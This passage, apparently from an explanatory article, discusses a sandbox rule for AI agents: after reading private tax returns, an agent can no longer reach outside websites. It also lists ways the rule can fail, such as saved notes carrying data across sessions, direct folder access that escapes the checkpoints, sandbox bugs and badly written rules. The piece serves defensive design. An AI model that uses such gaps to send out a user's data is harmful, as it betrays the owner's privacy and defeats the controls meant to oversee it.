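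A household could use the same idea for tax returns. After reading them, the agent could answer the owner's question but could no longer contact strangers' websites. The owner would get help with a task that strict isolation rules out. The rule would also have to cover email and other ways of sending data out. As with Meta's Rule of Two, the agent's saved notes could defeat the rule if a later session started with an empty history.

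Strands Box is a developer preview that currently runs only on Macs with Apple's own processors. If the owner gives the agent direct access to a folder, the checkpoints don't record what it reads there, so the rule works only if he doesn't give it direct access to the tax folder. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the sandbox relies on a lot of complex code, and that a bug in it could let an agent get around the rules. He also concedes that the rules can be hard to read and write, and suggests having a coding agent write them. The owner would still need to test those rules, because a mistake could leave open a way out that he meant to block.
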